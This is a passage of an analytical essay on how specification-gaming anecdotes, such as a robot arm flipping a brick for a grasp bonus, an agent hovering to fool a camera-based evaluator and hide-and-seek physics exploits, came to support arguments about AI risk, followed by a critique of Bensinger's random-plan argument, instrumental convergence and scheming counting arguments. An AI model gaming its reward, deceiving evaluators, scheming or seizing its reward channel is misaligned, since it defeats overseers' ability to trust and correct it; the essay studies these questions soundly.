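Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a large Lego brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). They used gradient-based RL. One network learned to estimate how much reward an action would eventually lead to, and the algorithm adjusted a second network, the policy, towards actions with higher estimates.

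The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacking bricks, because random movements almost never stack anything. The researchers therefore also rewarded the steps along the way. In the version they chose, the arm received up to 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for completing the stack, with smaller increases as it got closer to each goal. The software counted a brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, which the researchers describe as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

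While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues calculated the grasping bonus from the height of the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the bonus by flipping the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the point was on the bottom face. The robot arm could therefore raise it by turning the brick upside down, without lifting the brick off the table.

Krakovna and colleagues present the flip as the agent's way of avoiding the whole stacking task. The original paper mentions it alongside two other failures in a single sentence about designing the bonuses. In one, the agent learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick and would not stack it, because it would have lost the grasping bonus before it began to earn the stacking reward. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents with different random starting networks for each experimental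 condition, but they do not say how many flipped the brick.

The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The researchers also found a way to do without the bonuses. They started each practice episode at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller, so the new agent was often close to finishing. A plain reward for stacked bricks was then enough for the agent to learn the task in every training run. Unlike correcting the measurement, this repair removes the need for an intermediate proxy.

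Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), replaced the hand-written formula with a reward model that learned from people's comparisons of short clips. Krakovna and colleagues report that one agent in this work was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the hand looked to the person watching as if it was holding the object.

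Training would favour any behaviour that looked like grasping in the clips, whether or not the agent had any notion of an evaluator, though Krakovna and colleagues write that it learned to "fool" the evaluator. Moving in front of the object is probably also much easier than gripping it firmly. They add that further feedback can correct an agent that exploits a reward model's mistakes, but more feedback from the same camera angle would presumably not have helped much here, since the evaluators' view was the problem. They do not say how often the false grasp appeared.

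### Hide-and-seek

In the cases so far, only the designers could close a loophole, and several of them didn't try. In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, which described an experiment where the agents' opponents could close one. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward while all of them were out of sight, and the seekers earned reward when they could see a hider. Any agent could move objects or lock them in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Both teams learned through gradient-based RL by playing against each other.

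The strategies appeared in this order:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders used boxes to build shelters.
3. The seekers pushed ramps up against the shelters and climbed over the walls.
4. The hiders locked the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, and then rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked the boxes as well before they built their shelter.

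The researchers called the fifth strategy box surfing. The simulation let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the floor, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box too. The researchers had not foreseen this, but they didn't have to fix it, because the hiders' next strategy left the seekers with no box to ride.

Agents also found errors in the contact physics. Some hiders removed ramps from the play area, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The same kind of training, with the same simple reward, had also produced strategies that a child who has played the game would understand, such as building shelters and locking ramps.

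## How did the anecdotes become a picture of AI in general?

Krakovna's public spreadsheet of gamed objectives includes the hide-and-seek agents. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet with about 70 entries, describes seekers that surfed on boxes and hiders that removed ramps from the play area. It also describes a rarer behavior, in which hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly. It leaves out the shelters and the locked ramps because they were not exploits, so anyone who relies on the list learns about only the strangest part of the experiment.

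By the late 2010s, writers on AI risk were citing such cases as evidence that a capable AI will take any plan that scores well. The dates, and what the writers say about their own motives, suggest that the main theorists already had this idea before they drew on the cases. That would weaken the cases as evidence, because examples people pick to illustrate a belief support it less than the observations that led them to it. People who trained RL agents may have learned the idea from their own work, though the evidence for that is thinner.

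### Wishes, beetles and paperclips

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, imagined a machine that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask the machine to get her far away from the middle of it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear of the building, which satisfies the request. The machine keeps whichever course of events meets the condition, without any thinking, so if an explosion was more likely than a rescue, you will probably get the explosion. The result depends on how likely each outcome was beforehand, just as a sampled plan depends on the prior over plans.

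Yudkowsky took another example from biology in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007). Some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. But a predator that breeds freely leaves more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so restraint tends to die out within the group. Selection between groups can overcome this only under conditions more extreme than any found in nature. The essay describes how the biologist Michael J. Wade created such conditions in the laboratory by repeatedly selecting the groups of beetles with the fewest adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

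In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked why the earlier biologists had not thought of that possibility. He answered that human preferences shape which plans a human brain produces first. Someone who has to keep a population small will think of having fewer children, but not of eating the daughters. Natural selection has no such preferences, and it produces whatever works and is within reach. He concluded more generally that people have no grounds for using their own brains to predict a process whose causal structure is so different.

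That is already most of the random-plan picture, and its only support is a hypothetical machine and an experiment on insects. A close computer parallel had existed since 1994. In Larry Yaeger's simulated world, organisms used energy to stay alive but not to give birth, and one species evolved to sit around, mate and eat its young. An anonymous contributor submitted the case to Krakovna's list more than twenty years later.

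Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an advanced AI with almost any goal would resist shutdown and try to gather resources, since both would help it achieve the goal. He drew mainly on the theory of rational choice and opened with an imaginary chess robot, but he also used at least one real case. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, invented rules of thumb and rated them by usefulness. One rule did no useful work but earned a very high rating by finding the program's most valuable ideas and adding its own name to the list of their creators.

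By then, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he introduced the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI satisfies its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. For example, an AI whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. A later chapter describes Layzell's evolved radio as a warning about software that searches widely for solutions.

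The imaginary examples did not convince everyone. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, collected several of them, including the paperclips, in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* and found them "kind of silly". He had never come across one where he could see how it would happen.

So the theory was in print before Murphy's program paused Tetris (2013), the boat circled its lagoon (2016) and the robot arm flipped its brick (2017), and those cases cannot have produced it. Older cases could have, because Sims, Thompson and Feldt had all published by 1998, and theorists may also have heard of others in conversation. But Omohundro and Bostrom used real cases to illustrate arguments that don't depend on them.

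### From laboratory stories to public lists

For a long time, most of these stories weren't written down. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually saw an exploit as a nuisance, so they fixed the bug and moved on. The story might survive as a joke in a talk. They call this an oral tradition and warn that its stories are prone to errors and can be lost. RL researchers also passed stories on by word of mouth. The one about a football robot that vibrated next to the ball to touch it as often as possible goes back to what David Andre and Astro Teller privately told Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher.

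That attribution comes from *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a thread that the researcher Stuart Armstrong started on LessWrong in the mid-2010s. Armstrong offered his examples "to motivate thought" about how AI systems could misbehave, so he already had the worry and wanted material for it. He listed six:

- the paused game of Tetris
- a simulated bicycle rider that earned reward for progress towards a goal and rode in circles
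- the football robot
- Eurisko's credit-claiming rule
- a computer game whose characters turned up with monstrous weapons that nobody had designed
- a program that may have told men's irises from women's by the mascara in the photographs

A commenter checked the list, accepting four of the six examples and rejecting two. The weapons came from a networking fault in the game *Elite Dangerous*, which no AI had learned to exploit. The mascara example was a flaw in the data, not misbehaviour.

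Other commenters added their own stories. One had used a scheduling program to reduce how often pupils walked between two school buildings a kilometre apart. The commenter had forgotten to enter any distances for the cafeteria, so the program treated them as zero. It routed every pupil through the cafeteria and reported a timetable with no walking.

Several collections appeared close together in early 2018. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018) on 11 February and noted that the list was highly incomplete. Three days later Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, published the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Krakovna credits him with the flipped brick in her spreadsheet. Irpan's main complaint was that RL agents often fail to learn anything useful, a different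 worry from Armstrong's.

Lehman and colleagues posted their collection in March. They had asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. They wanted biologists to see how lifelike and creative digital evolution could be. They also compared evolution to a genie that grants wishes literally, and two of their four categories cover badly chosen scores and exploited bugs. The other two cover solutions better than the experimenter had expected and solutions that resembled something in nature.

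Armstrong recommended the paper to LessWrong readers in *The many ways AIs behave badly* (2018), but with a different emphasis. He stressed that current agents already did these things, so the examples were "not theoretical arguments" about a future superintelligence. He was using the anecdotes as evidence in a debate that most of their contributors had not taken part in.

Krakovna's list followed in April. It combined the earlier collections, including those of Irpan, Lehman and colleagues, the essayist Gwern Branwen and the Google researcher Catherine Olsson. It started with 30 cases, and readers later contributed another 20 through an online form. Krakovna estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it, and its popularity surprised her. She found it most useful with people who heard about a single exploit and replied that the designer could just close that loophole, a reply that is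 less persuasive after fifty exploits.

Some readers were already persuaded. One LessWrong user thought the cases were great fun but so obvious that it was hard to see who needed convincing. Another was glad to have examples that had definitely happened, after years of making them up on the spot. *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* also moves from invented examples to real ones. It begins with Isaac Asimov's stories about robots whose safety rules always turn out to have a loophole, then turns to real cases because they make the point more convincing.

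The list soon reached a wider audience. In August, Simonite (2018) quoted Olsson in *Wired*: "Today's algorithms do what you say, not what you meant." In November, the blog kottke.org linked to the spreadsheet under the title *How AI Agents Cheat*.

### From examples to a general problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, tried to steer the subject away from superintelligence. They thought extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation and that discussing accidents with current machine learning was more useful. They defined reward hacking as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent. Their running example was a fictional office cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess. It might switch off its own vision, cover the mess with something it can't see through, or hide from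 people who could point out more mess.

They also mentioned Layzell's radio, and argued that reward hacking was probably a deep and general problem because it had turned up in so many different areas. This variety is better evidence than the number of cases, because a single faulty simulator could produce dozens of exploits but could not explain gaming in evolved circuits, simulated bicycles and program repair. It is good evidence that the problem can arise almost anywhere someone optimises a score, though we can learn little from it about how often the problem does arise.

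Amodei and colleagues distinguished reward hacking from negative side effects. A robot might carry a box across a room exactly as its designer wanted but knock over a vase on the way, because the objective did not mention vases. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because the world is already fairly well arranged for people and a random change is more likely to make it much worse than much better. An argument from gamed objectives to catastrophe needs a step like this one, since some gaming, such as a boat going round in circles, harms nobody. Amodei and colleagues also suggested that an agent might have to be quite sophisticated before it could hack its reward in a dangerous way, which could explain why so few people had studied the problem.

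Dario Amodei and Jack Clark wrote OpenAI's post about the boat later that year, so the most famous example of reward hacking came after the definition it now illustrates.

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had about 60 examples. They argued that even exploits of simulator bugs are relevant to the real world, because designers make false assumptions about the real world too. For example, someone who builds an AI to manage traffic may assume, without thinking about it, that the road network's software has no security holes that a sufficiently clever agent could find. As an extreme case, they imagined a very advanced AI taking over the computer it runs on and setting its own reward to a high value. They expected these problems to grow as AI systems became more capable.

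None of the cases on the list came close to that last scenario. Krakovna had noted earlier that the list contained no real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents at the time could do so little. The prediction therefore rests on reasoning about what a stronger optimizer could find. The examples make that reasoning easier to believe because they show weak optimizers finding things their designers had missed.

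After that, papers cited the theory and the cases together. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a formal treatment of the subject, cites both Omohundro's paper and the 2020 post, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) still cites the post alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### What people who trained agents remember

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would learn the way brains do, thinks the general picture came from experience. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he tells doubters to find someone who built RL agents or planning programs in the 2010s or earlier. Such people, he writes, know from "lived experience" that these algorithms are normally ruthless "when they work at all", and that preventing this takes deliberate effort. He says this is because researchers designed the algorithms to find actions that maximise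 an objective by any means available.

This is plausible, and it would give the belief a source independent of thought experiments about wishes. Someone who has spent years repairing reward functions has probably seen more failures than any list contains, including many too dull to write up. But Byrnes doesn't quote or report surveying any of these people. His only reference there is the 2020 DeepMind post, which draws on Krakovna's list.

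The word "ruthless" also goes beyond what the old agents did. CoastRunners contains boats, targets and a finish line, but nobody who can get hurt. An agent that maximises its score there has taken its objective literally, but the game could not test whether it would also disregard people.

RL researchers' published reactions were mostly practical. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed the circling bicycle and the vibrating football robot. They treated both cases as a fault in how people wrote rewards, and they fixed one version of it with the theorem about shaping bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. Nearly twenty years later, Irpan was mostly frustrated that his field's algorithms didn't work. Byrnes's qualification "when they work at all" applies to much of this history. People with such experience could reasonably expect any new reward function to have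 a loophole without concluding that the plan an agent finds will be alien.

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) says that failures in the style of a literal-minded genie were "a mainstay of 2010s alignment discourse", but that after ChatGPT came out, the subject became unfashionable in many circles and almost a joke. People pointed out that a language model asked to help make paperclips helps as a person would and does not try to wipe anyone out. Byrnes attributes this to the models' imitation of human text and still expects the old failures to return in future systems of another kind.

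If his account is right, opinion shifted because people were looking at different systems, not because anybody had found a mistake in the old cases. Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's arguments were no weaker in 2023 than in 2008. So for many people the belief probably depended on what the AI of the day was like, even if the theorists who first stated it had other grounds.

### A tank story without a source

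Three weeks after *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky told another story, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on photographs with and without tanks, and it passed their tests perfectly. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky said he had seen several versions of the story and never found the original source, and he warned that it "might or might not be fact".

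Branwen looked for the source, partly because the story would have been useful to AI safety. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he concludes that the incident probably never happened. The versions differ in nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, the camera is on the ground or on a satellite, and the giveaway is clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed.

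The tank story most likely began in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin attended a talk about a network that could detect tanks and asked whether it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. As far as Branwen could find, nobody ever showed that this was the case. The best candidate for the research is a project by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, whose published work describes a processing step that removes overall brightness from the pictures. Kanal later remembered the project as a success that the Army classified.

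The story became more definite as people repeated it. Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* that an article from 1992 still introduced it as a "legend". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told it in nearly the same words in a book that year but left out the word "legend". Branwen found a newer story that also changed in the retelling. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. A year later an online article presented it as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

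The tank story is probably false, and it is about biased data rather than gaming an objective. But it led Branwen to recommend that people use real examples instead and to collect some on the same page. Krakovna's spreadsheet, the best-known list of real cases, credits that page for several entries, including the bicycle and hide-and-seek.

Unlike the tank story, the real cases have known sources, but they change in the retelling too. In Armstrong's thread, the bicycle rider goes round in tiny circles near where it started, while in the spreadsheet it circles the goal. Readers can settle the difference by checking the original paper.

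### What a list of surprises leaves out

Krakovna's spreadsheet has columns for a title, a description, a video, the original paper and the person who suggested the entry. It has no columns for how many times the researchers ran the experiment, how many runs contained the exploit, or whether a fix worked.

Without such figures, the length of the list says almost nothing about how common gaming was. Let N be the number of projects in which somebody trained or evolved a system to raise a score, g the share of them in which the system gamed it, and r the chance that a gamed case reached the list. The expected number of entries is

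L = N · g · r

With L = 70 entries and, for illustration, N = 10,000 projects, systems gamed their objectives in 0.7 percent of projects if every case reached the list, and in 70 percent if only one case in a hundred did. Nobody knows r, the fraction of cases that reached the list. Lehman and colleagues describe researchers quietly fixing bugs, which suggests that r was low, so gaming may have been far more common than a list of 70 entries implies. Krakovna and colleagues may well be right that these behaviours are common, but we can't confirm that from the list.

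The list also probably makes gaming look stranger than it was. Suppose that out of 1,000 gamed objectives, 100 involved a bizarre trick and 900 an obvious shortcut. If half of the bizarre cases but only one in twenty of the obvious ones reached the list, it would contain 50 bizarre cases and 45 obvious ones. More than half of the list would then be bizarre, compared with a tenth of all cases. These numbers are also invented, but the direction of the bias is hard to doubt, because researchers retell what surprises them and Lehman and colleagues set out to collect surprises. The random-plan picture predicts strange behavior, so this bias matters more when judging that picture than a miscount would.

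Surprise is also a poor measure of strangeness. Lehman and colleagues call it part of the experimenter's subjective experience and ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that an outcome was easy to predict. They mean to defend experimenters who missed something that looks obvious in retrospect. But if surprise depends on the experimenter, a case can also be listed because its designer overlooked something, even when the plan itself was simple.

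The entries are not independent either. Three of them come from Sims's creatures, and three more from a single 2018 study of reward models in Atari games. At least a dozen came through the collection by Lehman and colleagues. When the same exploit appears on four lists, all four entries usually trace back to a single report.

The spreadsheet also leaves out successful runs. Its entry on Layzell's circuits describes a search that was supposed to build an oscillator and built a radio instead, but doesn't mention that half of the runs produced real oscillators. The entry on the robot arm describes the flipped brick but not the final policies, which nearly always stacked the bricks. Repairs are missing too. Fifty loopholes are good evidence that designers keep leaving them, but not of how hard they are to close. Sims got rid of his falling towers with one change to the test, while Ofria needed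 three attempts to stop his organisms from getting faster.

The cases still prove that specification gaming happens. One well-documented example is enough to refute the belief that an optimizer will always do what its designer meant, and the lists contain dozens. Researchers have to count runs to find out how often specification gaming occurs, and few of the original papers include such counts. The case of the blinking platforms in Q*bert is a rare exception, but its estimate rests on only three runs.

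## What does the random-plan argument claim, and is it sound?

Rob Bensinger set out the random-plan picture in detail in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which MIRI published on its website in April 2023. He does not mention the boat, the flipped brick or any other case from the public lists. His argument is about what it would take to achieve something extremely hard, so it does not depend on whether those cases are real.

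His post gives ten reasons for pessimism, and three of them make up the argument about plans:

1. Most plans that would achieve a very hard goal would kill everyone if someone carried them out.
2. Current machine learning is on track to produce things that are more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of brilliant humans.
3. The difference between humans and random search lies in a lot of complicated machinery in the human brain, which an AI won't have by default.

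Bensinger's example of a very hard goal is fast whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain on a computer at high speed. He imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve this goal. He expects that carrying it out would kill all humans, partly because the project would require enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan would also be more likely to succeed if it included gathering resources and eliminating threats, which help with almost any goal. Human bodies and the food, water and air we need are resources, and people are a threat because they could build a rival AI. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe, but he thinks the vast majority are not. He locates the danger "in the task itself" and not in malice or self-awareness.

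His second premise is that AI is closer to a random plan than to a civilization of people like the mathematician John von Neumann, "in the ways that matter". He argues that developers are building powerful search processes, not friendly humans made of silicon. People trust plans, he says, because the plans they meet are usually weak or come from human brains, and he expects neither reason to apply to advanced AI. He admits in a footnote that neither a random plan nor a civilization of von Neumanns is a particularly good approximation of a machine learning system, but the premise only requires AI to be closer to the first. That makes it easier to believe but harder to test, since he doesn't say how anyone would measure the distance.

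Bensinger thinks the problem also applies to systems trained to imitate humans. In 2023 he was unsure whether systems like GPT could ever become capable of inventing whole-brain emulation. If they became capable of it, he expected them to work like an alien optimization process that is good at imitation, because most ways of imitating humans well don't involve being human. He compares this to modelling clouds, which doesn't require being a cloud.

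This is a good reason not to assume that a language model is a person inside. But a good weather model still produces realistic forecasts, and a system with alien workings could similarly produce human-like plans, at least for tasks that people know how to do. Bensinger's argument is strongest for goals that no human has achieved, where the system has no human plan to imitate.

Bensinger allows that a safe system is possible, but his third premise is why he thinks someone would have to work out how to build one. He argues that humans are not blank slates, so raising an AI like a child would not give it a human mind. Developers would have to reproduce the relevant machinery in detail, or build something new that draws from a narrower and much safer set of plans but is still powerful enough to matter. Scientific research would also take the system into situations unlike its training, where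 good behaviour might not carry over.

### What the prior does to the odds

As with Sims's creatures, the chance of drawing a particular plan, given that the plan drawn succeeds, depends on both its prior probability and its chance of success. Bensinger weights plans by length, presumably so that shorter plans are more likely. The usual way to do this gives a plan of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

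Suppose that under this prior, human-like plans have one ten-thousandth of the total weight of successful plans. A random draw is then human-like 0.01 percent of the time. Now suppose a different prior makes each human-like plan k times as likely, compared with the others, as it was before. If s is the original share, the new share is

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

With s = 0.0001, the drawn plan is human-like half the time when k = 9,999 and about 99 percent of the time when k = 1,000,000. The goal, the set of successful plans and each plan's chance of success are the same throughout.

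Under length weighting, a factor of a million corresponds to a difference of only 20 bits in plan length, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Ordinary computer text uses eight bits per character, so 20 bits is less than three characters. The choice of language could easily change the length of a plan by more than that. Bensinger says his claim holds for any existing formal language, which would mean that lethal plans dominate in all of them despite these differences. He doesn't show this, though it may be true.

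These numbers only concern whether a plan resembles one humans would make. People have planned wars, so a human-like plan is not necessarily safe.

### Would most successful plans be lethal?

One commenter on the post could not see why lethal plans would dominate if all we know is that the plan succeeds. We can see what success contributes by comparing two groups of plans. Let p_L be the average chance of success of a lethal plan and p_S that of a safe one, both weighted by the prior. Then

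odds of lethal to safe, given success = prior odds × p_L / p_S

Since p_L can't exceed 1, learning that the plan succeeds can multiply the odds that it is lethal rather than safe by at most 1/p_S. For example, if safe plans work one time in ten, those odds can rise at most tenfold, so lethal plans that were rare to begin with would still be rare.

This limit barely weakens Bensinger's thought experiment. Nearly every plan anyone could write down would fail to produce a brain emulation, so p_S is tiny and success could shift the odds enormously. The limit matters much more for a system that usually suggests workable plans, because the more competent the planner is, the less we learn about its plan from hearing that it worked.

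The length weighting also creates a difficulty for the argument, because extra steps for seizing resources make a plan longer. Adding 100 bits, about a dozen characters, divides a plan's weight by roughly 10³⁰. The commenter guessed that Bensinger would answer that a lethal plan is more likely to work and so has more minor variations that also work. The combined weight of these variations could make up for the extra length if there are enough of them, but someone would have to argue that there are.

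There is perhaps a better reason to believe the first premise. A plan short enough to get much weight in a length-weighted draw could not contain the full design of a brain scanner and everything else the project needs. It would have to start a process that worked out the design, probably a powerful search with no instructions about keeping people safe, so the draw looks dangerous. But a system that has already learned a great deal about engineering, and about what people want, would not need to start from such a short description.

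Another commenter thought this premise was the weakest part of the case for AI risk. People built airliners and microchips through trade and voluntary work, along with plenty of coercion, but hunter-gatherers who heard about them might assume that nobody could organize so much research and so many resources without enslaving much of society and killing anyone who got in the way. Someone replied that humans depend on one another, while an advanced AI might not depend on us at all, and compared our position to that of insects today. That reply is reasonable, but it introduces facts about the AI, such as what it needs and whether it cares about people. If those facts matter, the danger doesn't come only from the task.

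The philosopher David Thorstad raises a broader doubt about the instrumental convergence thesis, on which Bensinger relies. The thesis is the general form of Omohundro's claim that an AI with almost any goal would try to gather resources. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad examines the leading defences of the thesis and concludes that none of them establishes a version strong enough to show that AI will disempower humanity. He writes about what artificial agents would pursue, whereas Bensinger applies the thesis to plans, so the criticism does not automatically apply to Bensinger's version. But Bensinger gives only a few sentences of reasoning for that version, which is little support for a claim about "the vast majority" of successful plans.

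### Does training sample at random?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, attacked the second premise in a Twitter reply that Bensinger copied into the comments on his LessWrong post. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in the direction that reduces its error. Pope cited a paper as evidence that this is nothing like a random draw from all the networks that fit the data. He also thought humans were evidence against Bensinger's argument, because evolution searched for brains and brains search for plans, yet human plans don't look like random ones.

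One commenter responded that Bensinger meant random relative to human plans, and that of course humans don't look random to other humans. This answers part of Pope's objection. Another commenter conceded that if humans had been reliably ambitious and power-seeking, that would have been stronger evidence that superintelligent AI would be too. Humans aren't reliably like that, so this must count against the conclusion, though perhaps not by much. Humans are also only one example of what such a search can produce.

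One commenter replied to Pope's point about gradient descent that his paper, even if correct, showed only that training has a different bias from the one people had assumed. Training might favour large connected regions of similar networks, for instance, but it would still be sampling from the networks that fit the data, with that bias as its prior. Another commenter cited research on a procedure that fills a network with random numbers, checks whether it fits the data, and starts again if it doesn't. According to this commenter, the resulting networks have much the same biases as networks trained by gradient descent.

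If that is right, "random sampling" describes fairly accurately how training picks a network. But trained networks often handle new data well, so a random draw can produce something quite orderly when the prior favours simple networks. We can therefore infer very little about a network from the fact that it was drawn at random.

Pope made a similar point when he joined the discussion on MIRI's post. He wrote that any training process can be described as sampling with some prior, and that anyone arguing for doom has to say what the prior is and how it differs from the one behind human learning. He asked why length in a formal language should describe gradient descent well, and why it should do so better than it describes how people learn.

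A user called dxu asked why it wasn't enough that the two priors differ, since an AI with an arbitrary bias unlike ours would be unlikely to come up with the same kinds of plans, whatever that bias was. Pope didn't think this followed, because people's biases differ too. He said the brains of split-brain patients, whose two halves are largely disconnected, differ a lot from other people's, but these patients don't have alien values. He added that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like biases.

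Someone who sided with dxu then offered a better version of the argument, suggesting that Bensinger compare the distributions from which humans and large neural networks draw their plans. In this version, the human distribution has many peculiar features that come from our biology and culture. Large neural networks will lack these features, so their distribution will differ from ours much more than two people's distributions differ from each other. Because of instrumental convergence, this difference is a reason to expect disaster.

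This version no longer depends on weighting programs by length, and it gives researchers something to investigate, namely how far and in which direction an AI's plans differ from human ones. It still needs the first premise, because a system could be very unlike a human and also very cautious. It also assumes that networks will lack the human features, which was the point in dispute. Its author acknowledged that training on so much human text offered some hope, but put the burden of proof on anyone who expected things to go well. That may be sensible when everyone could die, but a rule about how careful to be doesn't establish how likely disaster is.

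Some people in the thread took a much stronger position than Pope. One argued that language models are "extremely human" because they learn from much the same data as people and develop similar internal representations. Someone else replied that the same argument would apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which could learn from the same data with the same objective without having to think like a person. They said researchers would have to look inside the models to settle the question. The first commenter agreed that similar representations would not guarantee good behaviour, since humans share them and still come into conflict. Pope expected the evidence to favour some convergence between brains and networks, but only by a small or moderate margin, which would not justify an extreme view either way.

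### A fact about plans or about planners?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Bensinger's framing of the problem. Ngo worried mainly about agents that try to achieve goals, and he felt Bensinger was dismissing this worry as a misconception. Others thought Bensinger was right to stress that the danger comes from hard problems in general and doesn't require a particular kind of agent.

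Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, argues that we can't predict what an AI will do from either instrumental convergence or Bensinger's claim unless we assume something about how the AI chooses. He uses "AI psychology" broadly, for anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals and its method of search. In his account, instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, while Bensinger's claim is about most plans that achieve one hard goal, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. Even Bensinger's length weighting is an assumption about how the AI chooses, because an AI that is averse to lying would settle on a different plan from one that hates people.

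Turner does think the world contributes something, which he calls the alignment tax. This is how much likelihood of success an AI gives up by considering only safe plans:

alignment tax = P(success with any plan allowed) − P(success with only safe plans allowed)

For example, if the best plan overall has a 90 percent chance of working and the best safe plan has an 80 percent chance, the tax is 10 percentage points. The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether the AI accepts the lower chance of success depends on how it makes decisions. The danger would come from the task if no safe plan could work, and entirely from the AI if safe plans were plentiful and worked just as well. Bensinger's example is presumably somewhere between these extremes, though nobody knows where.

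A commenter defended Bensinger with an analogy from physics. If two equal containers of gas are connected by an open door, closing the door will not trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side. In principle you could trap more by tracking the particles and moving the door quickly enough to let them through in only one direction. But it is still fair to explain the failure by saying that very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. Similarly, the commenter argued, "most successful plans are lethal" might be a good first explanation of why a real AI project killed everyone, even though a different AI could have chosen a safe plan.

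The explanation works so well for gas because a noticeably uneven split becomes extremely unlikely as the number of particles grows. With 100 particles, each equally likely to be on either side, the chance of finding more than 55 percent on the left is about 14 percent. With 10,000 particles it is below 1 in 10²³, and a real container holds vastly more. It doesn't matter who closes the door, because no ordinary way of closing it depends on where the particles are.

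A planner differs from a gas if it chooses plans for features that are connected to safety. Training on human text, or on people's judgments of what is acceptable, might create such a connection, and then a count of the plans would be a poor guide to the planner's choices. If the connection were weak, or failed on hard tasks, the gas analogy might still hold. The commenter didn't claim to know which was true, only that Turner hadn't ruled the analogy out. Turner allowed for a weaker conjecture, that training hard for success tends to produce AIs that choose dangerous plans, partly because so many plans are dangerous.

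This is a reasonable conjecture, but it concerns what training does, so thinking about the set of possible plans can't establish it. That is the main gap in Bensinger's argument too. Even if most successful plans are lethal under a length-weighted prior, his argument requires real systems to choose plans roughly according to that prior, and he mostly asserts that they will.

### Counting arguments

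Other arguments about AI risk have the same structure. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the general form: we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. People who disagree about these arguments often agree that Xs outnumber Ys but disagree about whether there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

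The best-known dispute is about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly planning to escape and gain power. In a report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed the argument that a schemer could have many different goals, while an AI that doesn't scheme must have benign ones. There are then more possible schemers, so training seems more likely to produce one. Belrose and Pope (2024) tried to debunk this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

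Belrose and Pope compare it to a counting argument about overfitting, where a network does well on its training data but fails on new data. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and must label 1,000 new pictures. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰ of these gets even 900 pictures right. A network with enough adjustable numbers could produce almost any of these labellings while still labelling its training pictures perfectly. Someone who only counted would conclude that the network was bound to fail, but networks regularly succeed at such tasks. Belrose and Pope attribute this mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we know no reason to prefer one. They also doubt that an AI has inner goals separate from its behaviour. If it doesn't, there may be no hidden goals to count.

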